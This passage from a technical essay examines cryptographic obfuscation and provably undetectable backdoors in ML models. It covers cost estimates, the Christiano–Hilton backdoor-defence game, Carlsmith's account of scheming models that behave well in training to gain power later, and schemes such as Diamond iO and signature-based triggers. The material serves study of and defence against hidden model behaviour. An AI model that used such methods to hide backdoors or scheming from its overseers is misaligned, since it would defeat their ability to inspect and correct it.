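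Nobody has proved that obfuscated circuits have to be so large. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, by Lu, Mazor and colleagues, gives the first general lower bound. Unless fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, an efficient obfuscator has to add at least about s/log s gates to some circuits with s gates and many output bits. For the language model's 3.5 × 10¹⁵ gates, s/log s is about 2 per cent of the total, though the theorem includes an unknown constant factor. In theory, then, someone could still find an obfuscator that makes a circuit only slightly larger and slower.

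Lu and colleagues rule out one shortcut, in which a supplier publishes most of the model as a large open database and obfuscates only a small circuit that looks things up in it. Under the same assumption, they prove that no general obfuscator can do this while keeping the size of the obfuscated circuit independent of the database. An honest supplier who wanted to protect the weights would have little use for this shortcut, because it makes most of them public.

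### What the backdoor adds

The cost of the backdoor depends on what the customer compares it with. The undetectability theorem compares the backdoored model with an obfuscated honest one, and its proof works only if the supplier has also padded the honest model to the same size. A customer would more naturally use the original model, as it came out of training. The figures below again assume 10²⁰ operations per gate:

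| | Compared with the padded, obfuscated honest model | Compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Same answers to all prompts without the trigger | Almost the same, apart from rounding |
| Size | Same | About 10²⁰ times as many gates as the original circuit |
| Speed | Same | About 2.5 × 10²² times as many operations |

The last figure is larger than 10²⁰ because the original model doesn't run as a Boolean circuit. Ordinary chips do each multiplication or addition in one operation, so processing the prompt takes about 1.4 × 10¹³ operations, which the supercomputer would finish in 14 microseconds.

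The middle column doesn't show how much the padding adds, since both models contain it. The backdoor's full overhead is measured against an honest model that the supplier obfuscates without padding. In the circuit that Kalavasis and colleagues describe, the second model roughly doubles the number of gates and adds another 11 billion years per token. If the supplier switches the weights instead, the backdoor adds little more than the trigger check. If decoding the typos and running the PRG takes 10 million gates, or about three-billionths of the honest circuit, it would add about 32 years per token.

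Without obfuscation, the same check would add 10 million gates to a circuit of 3.5 × 10¹⁵, with no noticeable loss of speed. Almost all of the extra computation comes from hiding the check, and the honest supplier has to do it as well. That supplier also has to produce the obfuscated network before the customer can use it. Writing out 3.5 × 10³⁵ units at 10¹⁸ a second would take another 11 billion years.

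## Obfuscation, backdoor defence and the comparison with deceptive alignment

An attacker plants every backdoor described so far, picking the trigger and keeping the key. AI safety researchers also worry about hidden behaviour that nobody plants. A model might learn to behave well during training and testing so that it can act differently later, when it has the chance. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, or scheming. The amount of computation that scheming needs matters because training favours models that do well at their tasks, and a model that uses computation for scheming has less left for the task.

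### The cost of scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as a model that understands how its developers train it and performs well in training to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans, and was trained with the usual methods on long, real-world tasks. His main reason is that very different goals would lead to the same good behaviour. For example, a model with the goal of making paperclips and a model with the goal of proving theorems could both benefit from getting through training unchanged and gaining influence afterwards.

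The main counterargument is that a schemer has to do extra reasoning. It has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal, keep checking whether the time has come to act, and tell real opportunities from traps its developers have set. If it sabotages work while people are still supervising it, it also has to plan the sabotage and cover it up.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer might use in deciding to play along. Suppose a network can do at most 10,000 steps in a row on each input, and uses ten of them to work out why it should do well before it starts on the task. That takes about 0.1 per cent of its computation. A schemer may need fewer parameters to represent its goal, because training can pick whichever power-seeking goal is simplest to represent, while an honest model needs a particular goal. Carlsmith estimates this saving at no more than a million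 parameters out of a trillion, or 0.0001 per cent. He therefore guesses that the extra computation outweighs the saving in parameters, though nobody knows how training trades one against the other.

He doesn't put much weight on these numbers. A model with some form of memory could decide once to scheme instead of reconsidering on every input, and other models could do the reasoning in parallel with the task. A model far more capable than its overseers might find it easy to deceive them. Training may also be too imprecise for a difference of 0.1 per cent to affect the result, and the point at which developers happen to stop training could matter more. Developers could put scheming models at a greater disadvantage by adding time pressure or setting more elaborate traps, but too much of this would also make honest models less useful.

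A planted backdoor can need much less computation than this. In the earlier language-model estimate, the trigger check took up a share of the circuit about 350,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's 0.1 per cent. But that check only compares a hidden code with a stored string, while a schemer has no code to look for and has to judge from context whether it would get away with misbehaving. Carlsmith thinks this judgement is probably harder than deciding to scheme.

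### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, used backdoors to study deceptive alignment mathematically. Cryptographers had already shown that examining a model by itself can be hopeless, so they gave the defender a particular input as well and asked whether it could recognise a trigger. Their game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all loan models of a certain design:

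1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function f from F and a probability distribution D over inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x\*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

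The defender sees the function's full description and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows.

It matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing x\*. Suppose F contains only functions that output 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others, and D makes all inputs equally likely. If the attacker could see x\* first, it could make x\* the special input of f and give f\* a different special input, chosen at random. With or without a backdoor, the defender would then see a function with a random special input, together with some other random input, so it could only guess. Under the actual rules, the attacker chooses f first, so f almost certainly outputs 0 on x\*. The attacker then has to use the only function in F that outputs 1 on x\* as f\*, and the defender can win almost every time by raising the alarm whenever the output is 1.

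For a defender with unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which measures how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive every possible pattern of 0s and 1s from functions in F. For example, rules that approve anyone who earns more than some threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can approve or refuse any one applicant, but they can't approve someone who earns 30,000 and refuse someone who earns 50,000. For neural networks, the VC dimension is roughly similar to the number of parameters.

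Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is never less than one half, and that it lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 when these bounds are above one half. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes at most one loan decision in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5 per cent of the time, and no defender can guarantee more than 99.95 per cent. If the backdoor changes one decision in a thousand, the upper limit falls to just over 50 per cent.

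The defender wins by retraining. If a backdoor can change at most one decision in a million, the defender labels about 200,000 random applications using the model it received and trains a new model on them. Even if the received model has a backdoor, there is at most a one-in-five chance that the sample includes an application on which that model differs from the original. The new model therefore usually gives the same answer as the original would. The defender repeats this about 2,000 times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the new models' answers, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the received model's answer.

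The attacker's best approach is to choose d inputs that can receive any pattern of answers, and to pick one pattern at random as f. Changing one answer gives another pattern that was just as likely to be picked, so even a defender with unlimited computing time can't tell which was the original. But the attacker can only change the answer on an input whose probability is at most ε. When ε is small, a random trigger is rarely one of these inputs.

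Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that needs no retraining. The defender picks a random function that mostly agrees with the one it received, favouring close matches, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. This works almost as well as retraining, and they think practical versions could need less computation.

### When the defender has limited time

The best learning method in the proof takes exponential time. To find out what a realistic defender can do, Christiano and colleagues required the defender to run in polynomial time and, to compensate, limited the attacker to backdoors that change a very small fraction of answers.

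They proved that if a class is efficiently learnable, it is also efficiently defendable. "Learnable" here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable, which requires that an efficient algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce a program that is very likely to match the unknown function on almost all inputs. The defender can use this algorithm for the retraining and otherwise proceed as before.

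A class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. For example, a class of 2ⁿ random functions on n-bit inputs can't be learned efficiently, because knowing a function's answers on some inputs doesn't help predict the rest. But any two of these functions almost certainly disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm. To make the game less one-sided, Christiano and colleagues also let each function override its answer on one chosen input. The attacker can then always insert a backdoor, but the defender can detect it by reading the function's description and checking whether the suspicious input is the overridden one.

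This check is easy because the override is visible. Obfuscation can hide it, and Christiano and colleagues used iO to prove that no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size Boolean circuits.

Their proof also needs a puncturable pseudorandom function, which lets the owner of the secret key K "puncture" it at one input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else but reveals nothing about the output at that input. One way to build such a function is to use K as the seed of a PRG and split the result into two new seeds, labelled 0 and 1. Each new seed is split in the same way until every input has its own seed, which determines its output. To puncture the key at the input 101, the owner publishes the seeds labelled 0, 11 and 100, which are enough to compute the seed of every input except 101. For the 640-bit loan application, a punctured key consists of 640 seeds, or about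 10 kilobytes if each has 128 bits.

The attacker's original function f is an obfuscated program that contains K. The backdoored function f\* is an obfuscated program that contains the key punctured at x\*, along with the wrong answer for x\*. The two differ on a single input. The proof changes one into the other:

1. Start with f and a random input. The trigger is also random, so f paired with x\* looks exactly the same.
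2. Replace K with the punctured key, and store the correct answer for x\* in the program. The program still computes the same function, so iO hides the change, as long as both programs have the same size.
3. Replace the stored answer with the wrong one. The punctured key reveals nothing about the correct answer, so no efficient defender can tell which of the two the program contains. The result is f\*.

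The defender has the trigger and the complete program but can do only negligibly better than guessing at the correct answer for x\*. That answer is better hidden than in the loan model of Kalavasis and colleagues, where the bank could expose a trigger by scrambling the low-order digits and running the model again. Here, changing even one bit of the input gives an unrelated answer, so the defender learns nothing from the comparison. With unlimited time, the defender could try every key until one matched the function's other answers, then compute the correct answer.

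The attacker gets this protection by using a function that has no other use. A loan model whose decisions looked random would fail the bank's accuracy tests. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but one might still exist for the models people actually use.

### Catching a backdoor by how it works

Defence can take much less computation than learning, as it does for decision trees. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time and follows the branch for that bit's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defence only counts the different bits the tree reads on the suspicious input, and flags the input if there are too many.

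If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached after reading k different bits receives a fraction 1/2ᵏ of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 17 or more bits is therefore below 1 per cent. Suppose a backdoored tree must change the answer on x\* while changing fewer than one answer in ten billion overall. All the inputs that share a leaf with x\* in both trees get the wrong answer, so the two paths to x\* must read at least 34 different bits between them. The original tree almost certainly reads at most 16 of these, so the backdoored tree must read at least 18.

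This takes no longer than running the tree once. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, the published version of the work, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) note that a defender who holds a tree could also learn its function efficiently by running it on inputs the defender chooses, but this takes many more runs. They call the faster method "mechanistic" because it depends on how the tree reaches its answer.

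Similar methods may be harder to find for other programs. One idea is to look at every gate in a formula and raise the alarm if its inputs form a rare combination. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this. It computes xₙ AND xₙ₋₁, except that it gives the wrong answer when every bit is 1 but the last. With three bits, it is

(x₁ OR (x₃ AND x₂)) AND x₂,

which differs from x₃ AND x₂ only on the input 110. In longer versions, the wrong answer becomes extremely rare, but each gate still receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. No single gate does anything unusual when the trigger arrives. Multiplying out the formula exposes the backdoor, because one part then checks whether all the bits from x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are 1. This backdoor needs only a few gates per input bit and no cryptography, although it fools only one simple test.

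### Training as the attacker

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, compares backdoor defence with deceptive alignment. In the comparison, the original function f is a model that behaves well everywhere, f\* is a deceptively aligned model, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x\* is an input that gives the model a reason to stop cooperating. The training process takes the attacker's place, since nobody tampers with a deceptively aligned model.

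At first the game seems to favour the defender. If the two models' outputs differed on much more than a fraction 1/d of training inputs, the bad behaviour would probably appear during training, and training would correct it. So the outputs of a deceptive model that survives training probably differ on fewer inputs than that, and a defender with enough computing power can then win the game.

But the Alignment Research Center doubts that the winning strategy would work on a real model. Retraining succeeds in the game because a small random sample usually misses a random trigger. A schemer's trigger wouldn't be random, because it would depend on the schemer's own reasoning about its situation. A new model trained similarly might become deceptive for the same reasons. A majority vote among many such models wouldn't help if they all made the same decision.

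The iO theorem is also an imperfect match for deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated puncturable function, and it isn't clear how it could. Developers usually train networks through many small adjustments, each of which slightly improves performance, but half of a cryptographic construction wouldn't improve it at all. Training also doesn't directly reward a response to a trigger that never appears in it. The hidden behaviour would have to arise as a by-product of something training does reward, such as general skill at planning.

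The Alignment Research Center takes a looser form of obfuscation more seriously. Trained networks are already very hard for people to understand, even when nobody has tried to hide anything in them. This could be enough to defeat existing inspection methods, though there is no proof that it would defeat better ones.

Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can watch the model being made. In the iO construction, anyone who knew the original key K could compute the correct answer for x\* and spot the backdoor immediately. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center therefore suggested in a 2024 talk that researchers study the training data and the model during training, to see when hidden behaviour appears. This is reasonable, but it may be harder than the comparison implies, because K is a single short string that is enough to expose the backdoor, while the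 record of a training run is enormous and nobody knows which part of it, if any, would expose hidden behaviour.

### What obfuscation does to the cost argument

If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists, a model can have hidden behaviour that leaves no trace in its ordinary answers or its weights. Kalavasis and colleagues proved this for an examiner who has only the model, and Christiano and colleagues proved it for one who also has the trigger.

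Neither theorem refutes Carlsmith's argument about computation. Checking for a trigger takes gates, and so does a punctured key. The backdoored and honest circuits are the same size only because the honest supplier pads its circuit, and there is no reason for training to pad an honest model. If training favours speed at all, a schemer is at a disadvantage, however small, to a model that does without the extra reasoning.

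The long running time of obfuscated models is not evidence that scheming takes much computation. Obfuscation takes so much because it has to hide the backdoor from every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented, whereas a schemer would only have to pass the tests its developers actually run. The extra steps Carlsmith describes a schemer taking are for planning and checking, and he doesn't count any work to disguise the weights. An ordinary network's weights might be hard enough to read without disguise.

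### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see any. They borrow a method computer scientists developed in the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of sums, and you want to know 595 + 1,431. You can pick a random number r, use the calculator to work out 595 + r and 1,431 − r, and then have it add the results. Each of the three calculations has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so the final answer is wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. If you repeat this with many values of r, the most common answer is almost certainly right, even if the calculator always gets 595 + 1,431 wrong.

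The same idea works for a model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. If they are close to a linear function of the inputs, the defender can draw two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, run the model on both, and extend the line to estimate the answer. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is uniformly random over all possible inputs, so the model is probably accurate there, whatever it does on the suspicious input. This is safer than averaging over nearby inputs, because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers across a whole neighbourhood without noticeably affecting its overall accuracy.

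The number of questions doesn't depend on how many fields the input has, and the defender needs no new labelled data. However, extending the line magnifies small errors. With n fields, the basic method requires the model to be 20n times more accurate on most inputs than the final answer needs to be. For a loan application with twenty fields, an answer within 0.04 of the right score requires a model that is usually within 0.0001. A better version loses less accuracy when the noise in the true answers is harmless. Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomial rules, where more accuracy is lost. For some rules on binary inputs, including shallow decision trees, they can produce a whole clean model.

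The method only queries the model, so it would work just as well on an obfuscated one. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Christiano and colleagues, because a pseudorandom function has no simple rule for the defender to use. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a different aim. They want an accurate answer that hardly depends on which model the supplier delivered, rather than the answer the original model would have given. They assume nothing about the supplier's honesty. The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of random samples, but usually has to assume that the simple rule holds.

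Loan decisions may not follow such a rule, and language is even further from following one. In the April lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026) listed as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. A defender would need a way to replace one prompt with several random-looking prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original.

Deceptive alignment raises a further problem. The guarantee is that the cleaned model behaves like one from a source the user already trusts, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest honest training as one such source. If honest training itself produces schemers, the guarantee doesn't protect against them. Vafa describes another defence, in which the supplier gives a cryptographic proof that it trained the model as agreed, but a schemer that emerged from honest training would also have a valid proof. Such proofs also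 can't rule out harmful training data, and they still require too much computation for large models.

Backdoors that attackers create by poisoning training data may be easier to deal with than cryptographic ones. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) examines whether working out such a trigger is computationally harder than installing it, if the defender has examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger. The backdoored model has to recognise its own trigger, so if the defender trains a detector with the same architecture and number of parameters, some setting of its weights will detect the trigger. With a trigger based on a pseudorandom generator (PRG), the model can check whether an input contains a valid seed, but nobody can efficiently recover such a seed from the model.

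Even with the weights, the defender still has to get the examples, and an attacker can make the trigger rare or hard to recognise. A deceptively aligned model may provide no examples until it first acts on its hidden goal.

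## Attempts to make general obfuscation affordable

The obfuscators with the strongest security proofs are far too slow to hide a backdoor in a real model, so researchers have looked for faster ones, which rely on newer assumptions or have no security proof. The two main attempts are Diamond iO, which uses lattices, and local mixing, which shuffles the gates of a circuit.

### Computing on encoded bits

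In Diamond iO, Suegami and colleagues have the user multiply matrices, which replaces the step of running an encryption algorithm inside a functional decryption for every input bit.

The scheme builds on an encoding that Boneh and others published in 2014. The encoding of a bit x is a row of numbers

c = s(A − xG) + e,

where s is a secret row of numbers, A is a public random matrix that belongs to one wire of the circuit, G is a fixed public matrix and e is a small error. If LWE is hard, c looks random to anyone without s.

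The user can compute on these encodings. Adding two of them gives an encoding of the sum. To multiply x₁ by x₂, the user works out

x₂c₁ + c₂G⁻¹(A₁) ≈ s(A₂G⁻¹(A₁) − x₁x₂G),

where G⁻¹(A₁) is a matrix of zeros and ones chosen so that G × G⁻¹(A₁) = A₁. The two terms that contain x₂sA₁ cancel, and what remains is an encoding of x₁x₂ with a slightly larger error. Its public matrix, A₂G⁻¹(A₁), depends on the circuit but not on the bits. The obfuscator can therefore work out in advance which matrix the intended circuit will end with.

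The user has to know x₂ to do the multiplication, so these encodings can't hide a program by themselves. As Buterin explains in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, the obfuscator first encrypts the hidden data with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and then encodes the bits of the ciphertext. The user can see those bits but can't tell what they mean. Running the program homomorphically on them gives an encrypted answer.

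To decrypt the encrypted answer, the user has to multiply it by the FHE decryption key. The obfuscator supplies this key only in encoded form, which is enough because the user knows the encrypted answer. A mask that depends on the circuit's final public matrix still hides the result. The obfuscator lets the user remove this mask only for the intended circuit, so a user who ran a different computation to extract the key would get nothing readable.

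### A different secret for every input

The obfuscator doesn't know which input the user will choose, so the user needs some way to insert it. Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, shows why two simple methods fail. If every possible input had its own matrix A, the obfuscated program would grow exponentially with the length of the input. If all inputs shared the same A and the same s, the user could subtract an encoding of 1 from an encoding of 0:

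s(A − 0·G) − s(A − 1·G) = sG.

Since G is public, this reveals s and breaks the scheme.

Diamond iO keeps A the same but gives each input its own secret. Each input position has two secret matrices, one for 0 and one for 1. The secret for an input is s multiplied by the matrices that match its bits. For the input 101, the secret is sS₁,₁S₂,₀S₃,₁, where the first subscript is the position and the second is the bit.

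The user never sees these matrices. The obfuscator publishes the starting value sB₀ and, for each position, two other matrices, which satisfy equations such as

B₀K₁,₁ = S₁,₁B₁ and B₁K₂,₀ = S₂,₀B₂.

Multiplying sB₀ by K₁,₁ gives sS₁,₁B₁, and multiplying that by K₂,₀ gives sS₁,₁S₂,₀B₂. The user continues this way through the last bit. One more published matrix turns the result into an encoding of the whole input under its own secret. The real scheme also adds small errors and carries the encrypted program along with the input. For the 640-bit loan application, 1,280 matrices cover all 2^640 inputs, and the user multiplies by 640 of them.

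These chains are the GGH15 encodings that Halevi and colleagues used in 2017. Earlier obfuscators ran whole programs through them, which turned out to be insecure. Diamond iO uses them only to prepare the input.

The basic scheme is secure only for programs whose outputs look random, unlike those of a loan-decision program. The obfuscator therefore flips each output bit if the corresponding bit of a public hash is 1, and the user computes the same hash to reverse the flips. The proof assumes the hash function is an ideal source of randomness, which no real hash function is. If a supplier used Diamond iO in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues, the backdoor's undetectability would also depend on this assumption.

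### Newer assumptions and attacks on them

Security rests on LWE and two less-tested assumptions. The first, evasive LWE, concerns published matrices K that satisfy BK = P. Anyone who has sB plus a small error can multiply it by K to get roughly sP. Evasive LWE is the assumption that K has no other use, meaning that if noisy versions of sB and sP look random together, they still look random to someone who also has K.

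The evasive LWE assumption is false in some cases. Suegami cites two 2025 papers with attacks on the form of evasive LWE used in the 2024 functional encryption scheme behind Diamond iO. One of them, by Hsieh, Jain and Lin, describes "zeroizing" attacks, the type that had broken graded encodings a decade earlier. According to Suegami, the designer can prevent the attacks either by rounding off part of the result or by fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance, so that nobody can choose a contrived one.

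The second assumption, all-product LWE, is new. It states that the encodings of all 2^L possible inputs look random together, where L is the number of input bits, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. Suegami could derive part of this from ordinary LWE by replacing the links of each chain with random values one at a time. The argument fails for the encodings of the inputs themselves because it would need a fresh random matrix for each input, and all the inputs share the same matrix A.

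In 2019, Chen and others used a kind of rank test to attack obfuscators that rely on products of secret matrices. The test arranges a program's outputs in a table, with one row for each first half of the input and one column for each second half. The product structure can give this table a much lower rank than a random one. Suegami and colleagues explain why all-product LWE avoids this attack, but that doesn't rule out new attacks, and PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, still lists cryptanalysis of both assumptions as work to do.

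Other lattice schemes also rely on new assumptions. In *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) use another new variant of LWE to build XiO, the obfuscator whose output is only slightly smaller than a truth table. They suggest parts of the scheme for cryptographers to try to attack.

### Six hours for four bits

The Diamond iO team announced its first implementation in May 2025 in *Hello, World* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), a post subtitled "the first signs of practical iO". The Zero Knowledge podcast interviewed the team and then reported in its newsletter, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit could take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file.

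A program with four input bits has 16 possible inputs, so with one output bit its truth table would fit in two bytes. The obfuscated version is about 25 billion times larger. The Maryland group's 16-bit password check took about as long to obfuscate in 2014 and filled 31 GB. The comparison shows that the work is still at an early stage, but not that obfuscation has become slower, because Diamond iO uses different security assumptions.

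Much of the scheme was also missing from the implementation. Suegami lists these gaps:

- The homomorphic part could only do linear operations, which rules out multiplying two hidden bits.
- The program encrypted a fixed key instead of a whole circuit.
- The hash step that extends the method to ordinary programs was absent.
- The team had found that its first pseudorandom function couldn't be proven secure.
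- The parameters might have been too small to be safe.

Only the method for inserting input bits matched the theoretical design. The six hours therefore don't include most of the work a complete obfuscator would have to do.

### What the larger speedup leaves behind

By June 2026, Suegami and colleagues had revised their paper and added estimates for the complete scheme. They estimate that the step turning functional encryption into iO is at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster than the old recursion. This step now accounts for less than 10^−31 per cent of the estimated evaluation time. Almost all the rest is decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme.

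Replacing the old recursion can't make the whole evaluation faster than the decryption, which still has to run. If both figures are close to the true values, the recursion took about 330 times as long as the decryption, so replacing it would make the whole evaluation about 330 times faster, not 2^118 times.

The percentage also implies a minimum for the total work. Inserting the input is one part in 10^33 of it, so even if that took a single operation, the evaluation would take more than 10^33 operations. A supercomputer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 32 million years. In reality, multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes a million multiplications, which raises the total to over 10^39 operations. A billion such supercomputers would need about 32,000 years.

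Buterin calls Diamond iO's running time "planetary" instead of "galactic", and thinks a few more optimizations might make the scheme usable for some purposes. Judging by the team's own percentage, those optimizations would probably have to be enormous.

Decryption is slow because the user runs one form of encrypted computation inside another. *MachinaIO*, Suegami and Bottazzi's project proposal, cites a 2017 measurement of the encodings alone, in which a tree of NAND gates with 1,024 encoded bits took 9.4 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds per gate. If adding FHE turned each gate of the hidden program into a million gates, evaluating one hidden gate at that rate would take about two and a half hours. The errors also grow with circuit depth, so deeper circuits need larger numbers, which take longer to multiply.

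### The 64-bit target

As in the 2013 method of Garg and colleagues, the team hopes to obfuscate only a small program that checks the user's FHE computation and decrypts the answer. The user would supply a SNARK, a short proof that the computation is correct, instead of a record of every intermediate value.

The proof then becomes part of the obfuscated program's input. Sora and Enrico estimated that suitable lattice-based proofs exceed 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, but their 2025 implementation could take only a few bits of input. They called input size the biggest obstacle to this plan.

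Their next goal is 64 input bits. A truth table of that size would have about 18 billion billion rows, so success would for the first time take the method beyond programs that a table could replace. The roadmap scheduled this for the third quarter of 2026. An April version, also titled *Machina iO*, let the team present an estimate of the hardware and running time instead of a working demonstration.

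To accept longer inputs, the team needs to stop errors from building up as the user inserts bits. By April, it had settled the high-level design of this "noise refreshing" but hadn't implemented it. The two spring versions of the roadmap put overall completion at 20 and 10 per cent. In August, PSE had two posts on obfuscation, the 2025 benchmark and a new series on decryption keys for FHE, and neither announced a 64-bit result.

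The work has also taken longer than planned. Sora and Enrico had aimed to run FHE and a pseudorandom function over the encodings by October 2025. The 2026 roadmap scheduled the pseudorandom function for the second or third quarter of that year.

Even a successful 64-bit demonstration might not have a full security proof, because some parameters would have to grow on the order of 2^L for the proof to apply. Sora and Enrico plan to ignore this until they build something for real use. Jain and Jin, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Mathematical Proofs of Equivalence*, find the same loss of security in all known general constructions and call it the "input-length barrier".

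### Shuffling the gates

Local mixing, which uses no lattices or number theory, repeatedly replaces small groups of a circuit's gates with different groups that compute the same function. The aim is to keep anyone from working out how the original circuit was organized.

The first step Buterin (2026) describes in *Obfuscation (Part III)* is to make the circuit reversible, so that someone who knows the final value on every wire could work backwards to the starting values. An AND gate isn't reversible, because 00, 01 and 10 all give 0. A long random circuit of such gates loses so much information that only a few outputs remain possible.

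Local mixing instead uses a gate with three wires, which flips the third wire unless the first is 0 and the second is 1. Applying the gate twice in a row restores the original values. Two of these gates, with some spare wires, can replace any ordinary gate. For example, a two-bit adder with eight ordinary gates becomes a circuit of 16 gates on 14 wires.

Reversible gates are easy to rewrite. Take a simpler gate, written a→b, which flips b if a is 1. The sequence

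b→c, a→b

has the same effect as

a→b, b→c, a→c.

Both sequences leave a unchanged, change b to a XOR b, and change c to b XOR c, where XOR is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. An obfuscator can therefore replace the first sequence with the second wherever the first appears. It can also insert the same gate twice in a row, since the two copies cancel, and then move them apart by swapping them with neighbouring gates that don't affect the same wires.

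Mixing is not enough on its own. The spare wires are supposed to start with fixed values, and a user might learn something about the circuit by setting them differently or by running the circuit backwards. A "hardening" step adds more wires and gates to prevent this. Another step, called gadgetization, reworks the circuit before mixing to remove information that mixing doesn't hide well.

There is no proof that breaking local mixing would require solving a standard hard problem. Designers of hash functions and ordinary ciphers also work without such proofs, and people trust the best designs because decades of attacks have failed. Local mixing has no such record, and earlier attempts to hide keys inside software that an attacker controls have mostly failed. Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet". Its designers hope that AI can help local mixing mature in a few years, rather than the three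 decades that hash functions took.

Mixing probably can't turn every pair of equivalent circuits into the same jumble. If a short series of replacements could turn any circuit into any equivalent one, that series would be an easily checked proof that the two were equivalent. Most complexity theorists believe that some equivalent circuits have no short proof of equivalence, and the circuits in the backdoor proof may be among them. Mixing would therefore have to leave differences behind and make them too hard to find, but nobody has shown that finding them is as hard as solving a known hard problem.

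### Optimism and the size of the program

Buterin compares obfuscation today with zk-SNARKs around 2010, according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography*. Zk-SNARKs are short proofs that show a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. Now that cryptographers know iO is possible, Buterin expects researchers and AI tools to reduce its running time by orders of magnitude.

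Some of this optimism is reasonable. Suegami and colleagues removed a factor of 2^118 from one step, and nobody has proved that the remaining steps must be slow. But their speedup relies on assumptions much less tested than those of Jain, Lin and Sahai. AI tools will also help people who try to break these schemes. A scheme that survived their attacks would be easier to trust, but the attacks could also eliminate the fast candidates.

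The programs Buterin has in mind are also small. One example in *Obfuscation* is a private voting system, in which an obfuscated program could hold the key to the encrypted votes and reveal only the result. That program has to hide a key and some rules for using it, whereas a supplier who obfuscates a language model has to hide billions of weights.

The earlier estimate for a 7-billion-parameter language model used 3.5 × 10^15 gates and 17,000 input bits to produce one token. At 9 milliseconds per gate, the encodings alone would take about a million years per token, and a million-fold overhead for FHE would raise this to a trillion years. The prompt is also more than 4,000 times longer than the input in the 2025 benchmark. Obfuscation time and file size would grow faster than the input, because each matrix also has to carry the bits of the whole input, but even if they grew only in proportion,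 preparing the matrices would take about three years and fill 210 terabytes. Moving the model outside the obfuscated part would help, but the user would still have to run it under FHE. *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) describes Google's software for running trained models this way, and its four published examples are all small models.

Tools weaker than iO may become practical sooner. Witness encryption lets someone lock a message so that anyone with a solution to a chosen puzzle can read it. iO would provide this by hiding the message in a program that releases it only for a correct solution, but a direct method might be much faster. In November 2026, David Tse, Nikhil Vanjani and Psi Vesely published a scheme called Praxis, which they describe as practical on an ordinary laptop (Torpey, 2026, *Stanford Professor’s Crypto Research Could Make Bitcoin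 More Anonymous*). Robin Linus, a Stanford doctoral student who works on Bitcoin, said his assessment depended on the scheme surviving independent review.

Even if Praxis is secure, it can't replace iO in the backdoor construction, because witness encryption hides a message rather than a computation. If a consultancy encrypted the word "approve" this way, the bank would see the encrypted message in the network, just as it would see an obfuscated password check.

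## Undetectable backdoors that need no obfuscation

No existing obfuscator can handle a useful neural network, so a supplier who wants a provably hidden backdoor today needs another method. Goldwasser and colleagues described two methods in 2022, when they first defined undetectable backdoors, and Bogdanov and colleagues presented one for deep networks at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. All three leave the model about as small and fast as before, but the supplier has to accept weaker secrecy, a narrower class of models or less control over what the backdoor does.

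### A check that anyone can see

The simplest method is the signature check on its own, without obfuscation. Goldwasser and colleagues also let the customer choose the answer. The input to an ordinary model h then contains a message w, a single bit y for the answer the customer wants, and a signature σ. The new model outputs

y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

A signature-based backdoor can be added to any model. Outsiders can't forge a signature even if they have the weights, but they can find the signature check in the weights, so the backdoor is undetectable only to people who can only query the model (black-box access).

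The check adds little to the model. If the signatures are based on lattice problems, a four-layer network running alongside the original can perform the check, so a model with at least four layers gets no deeper.

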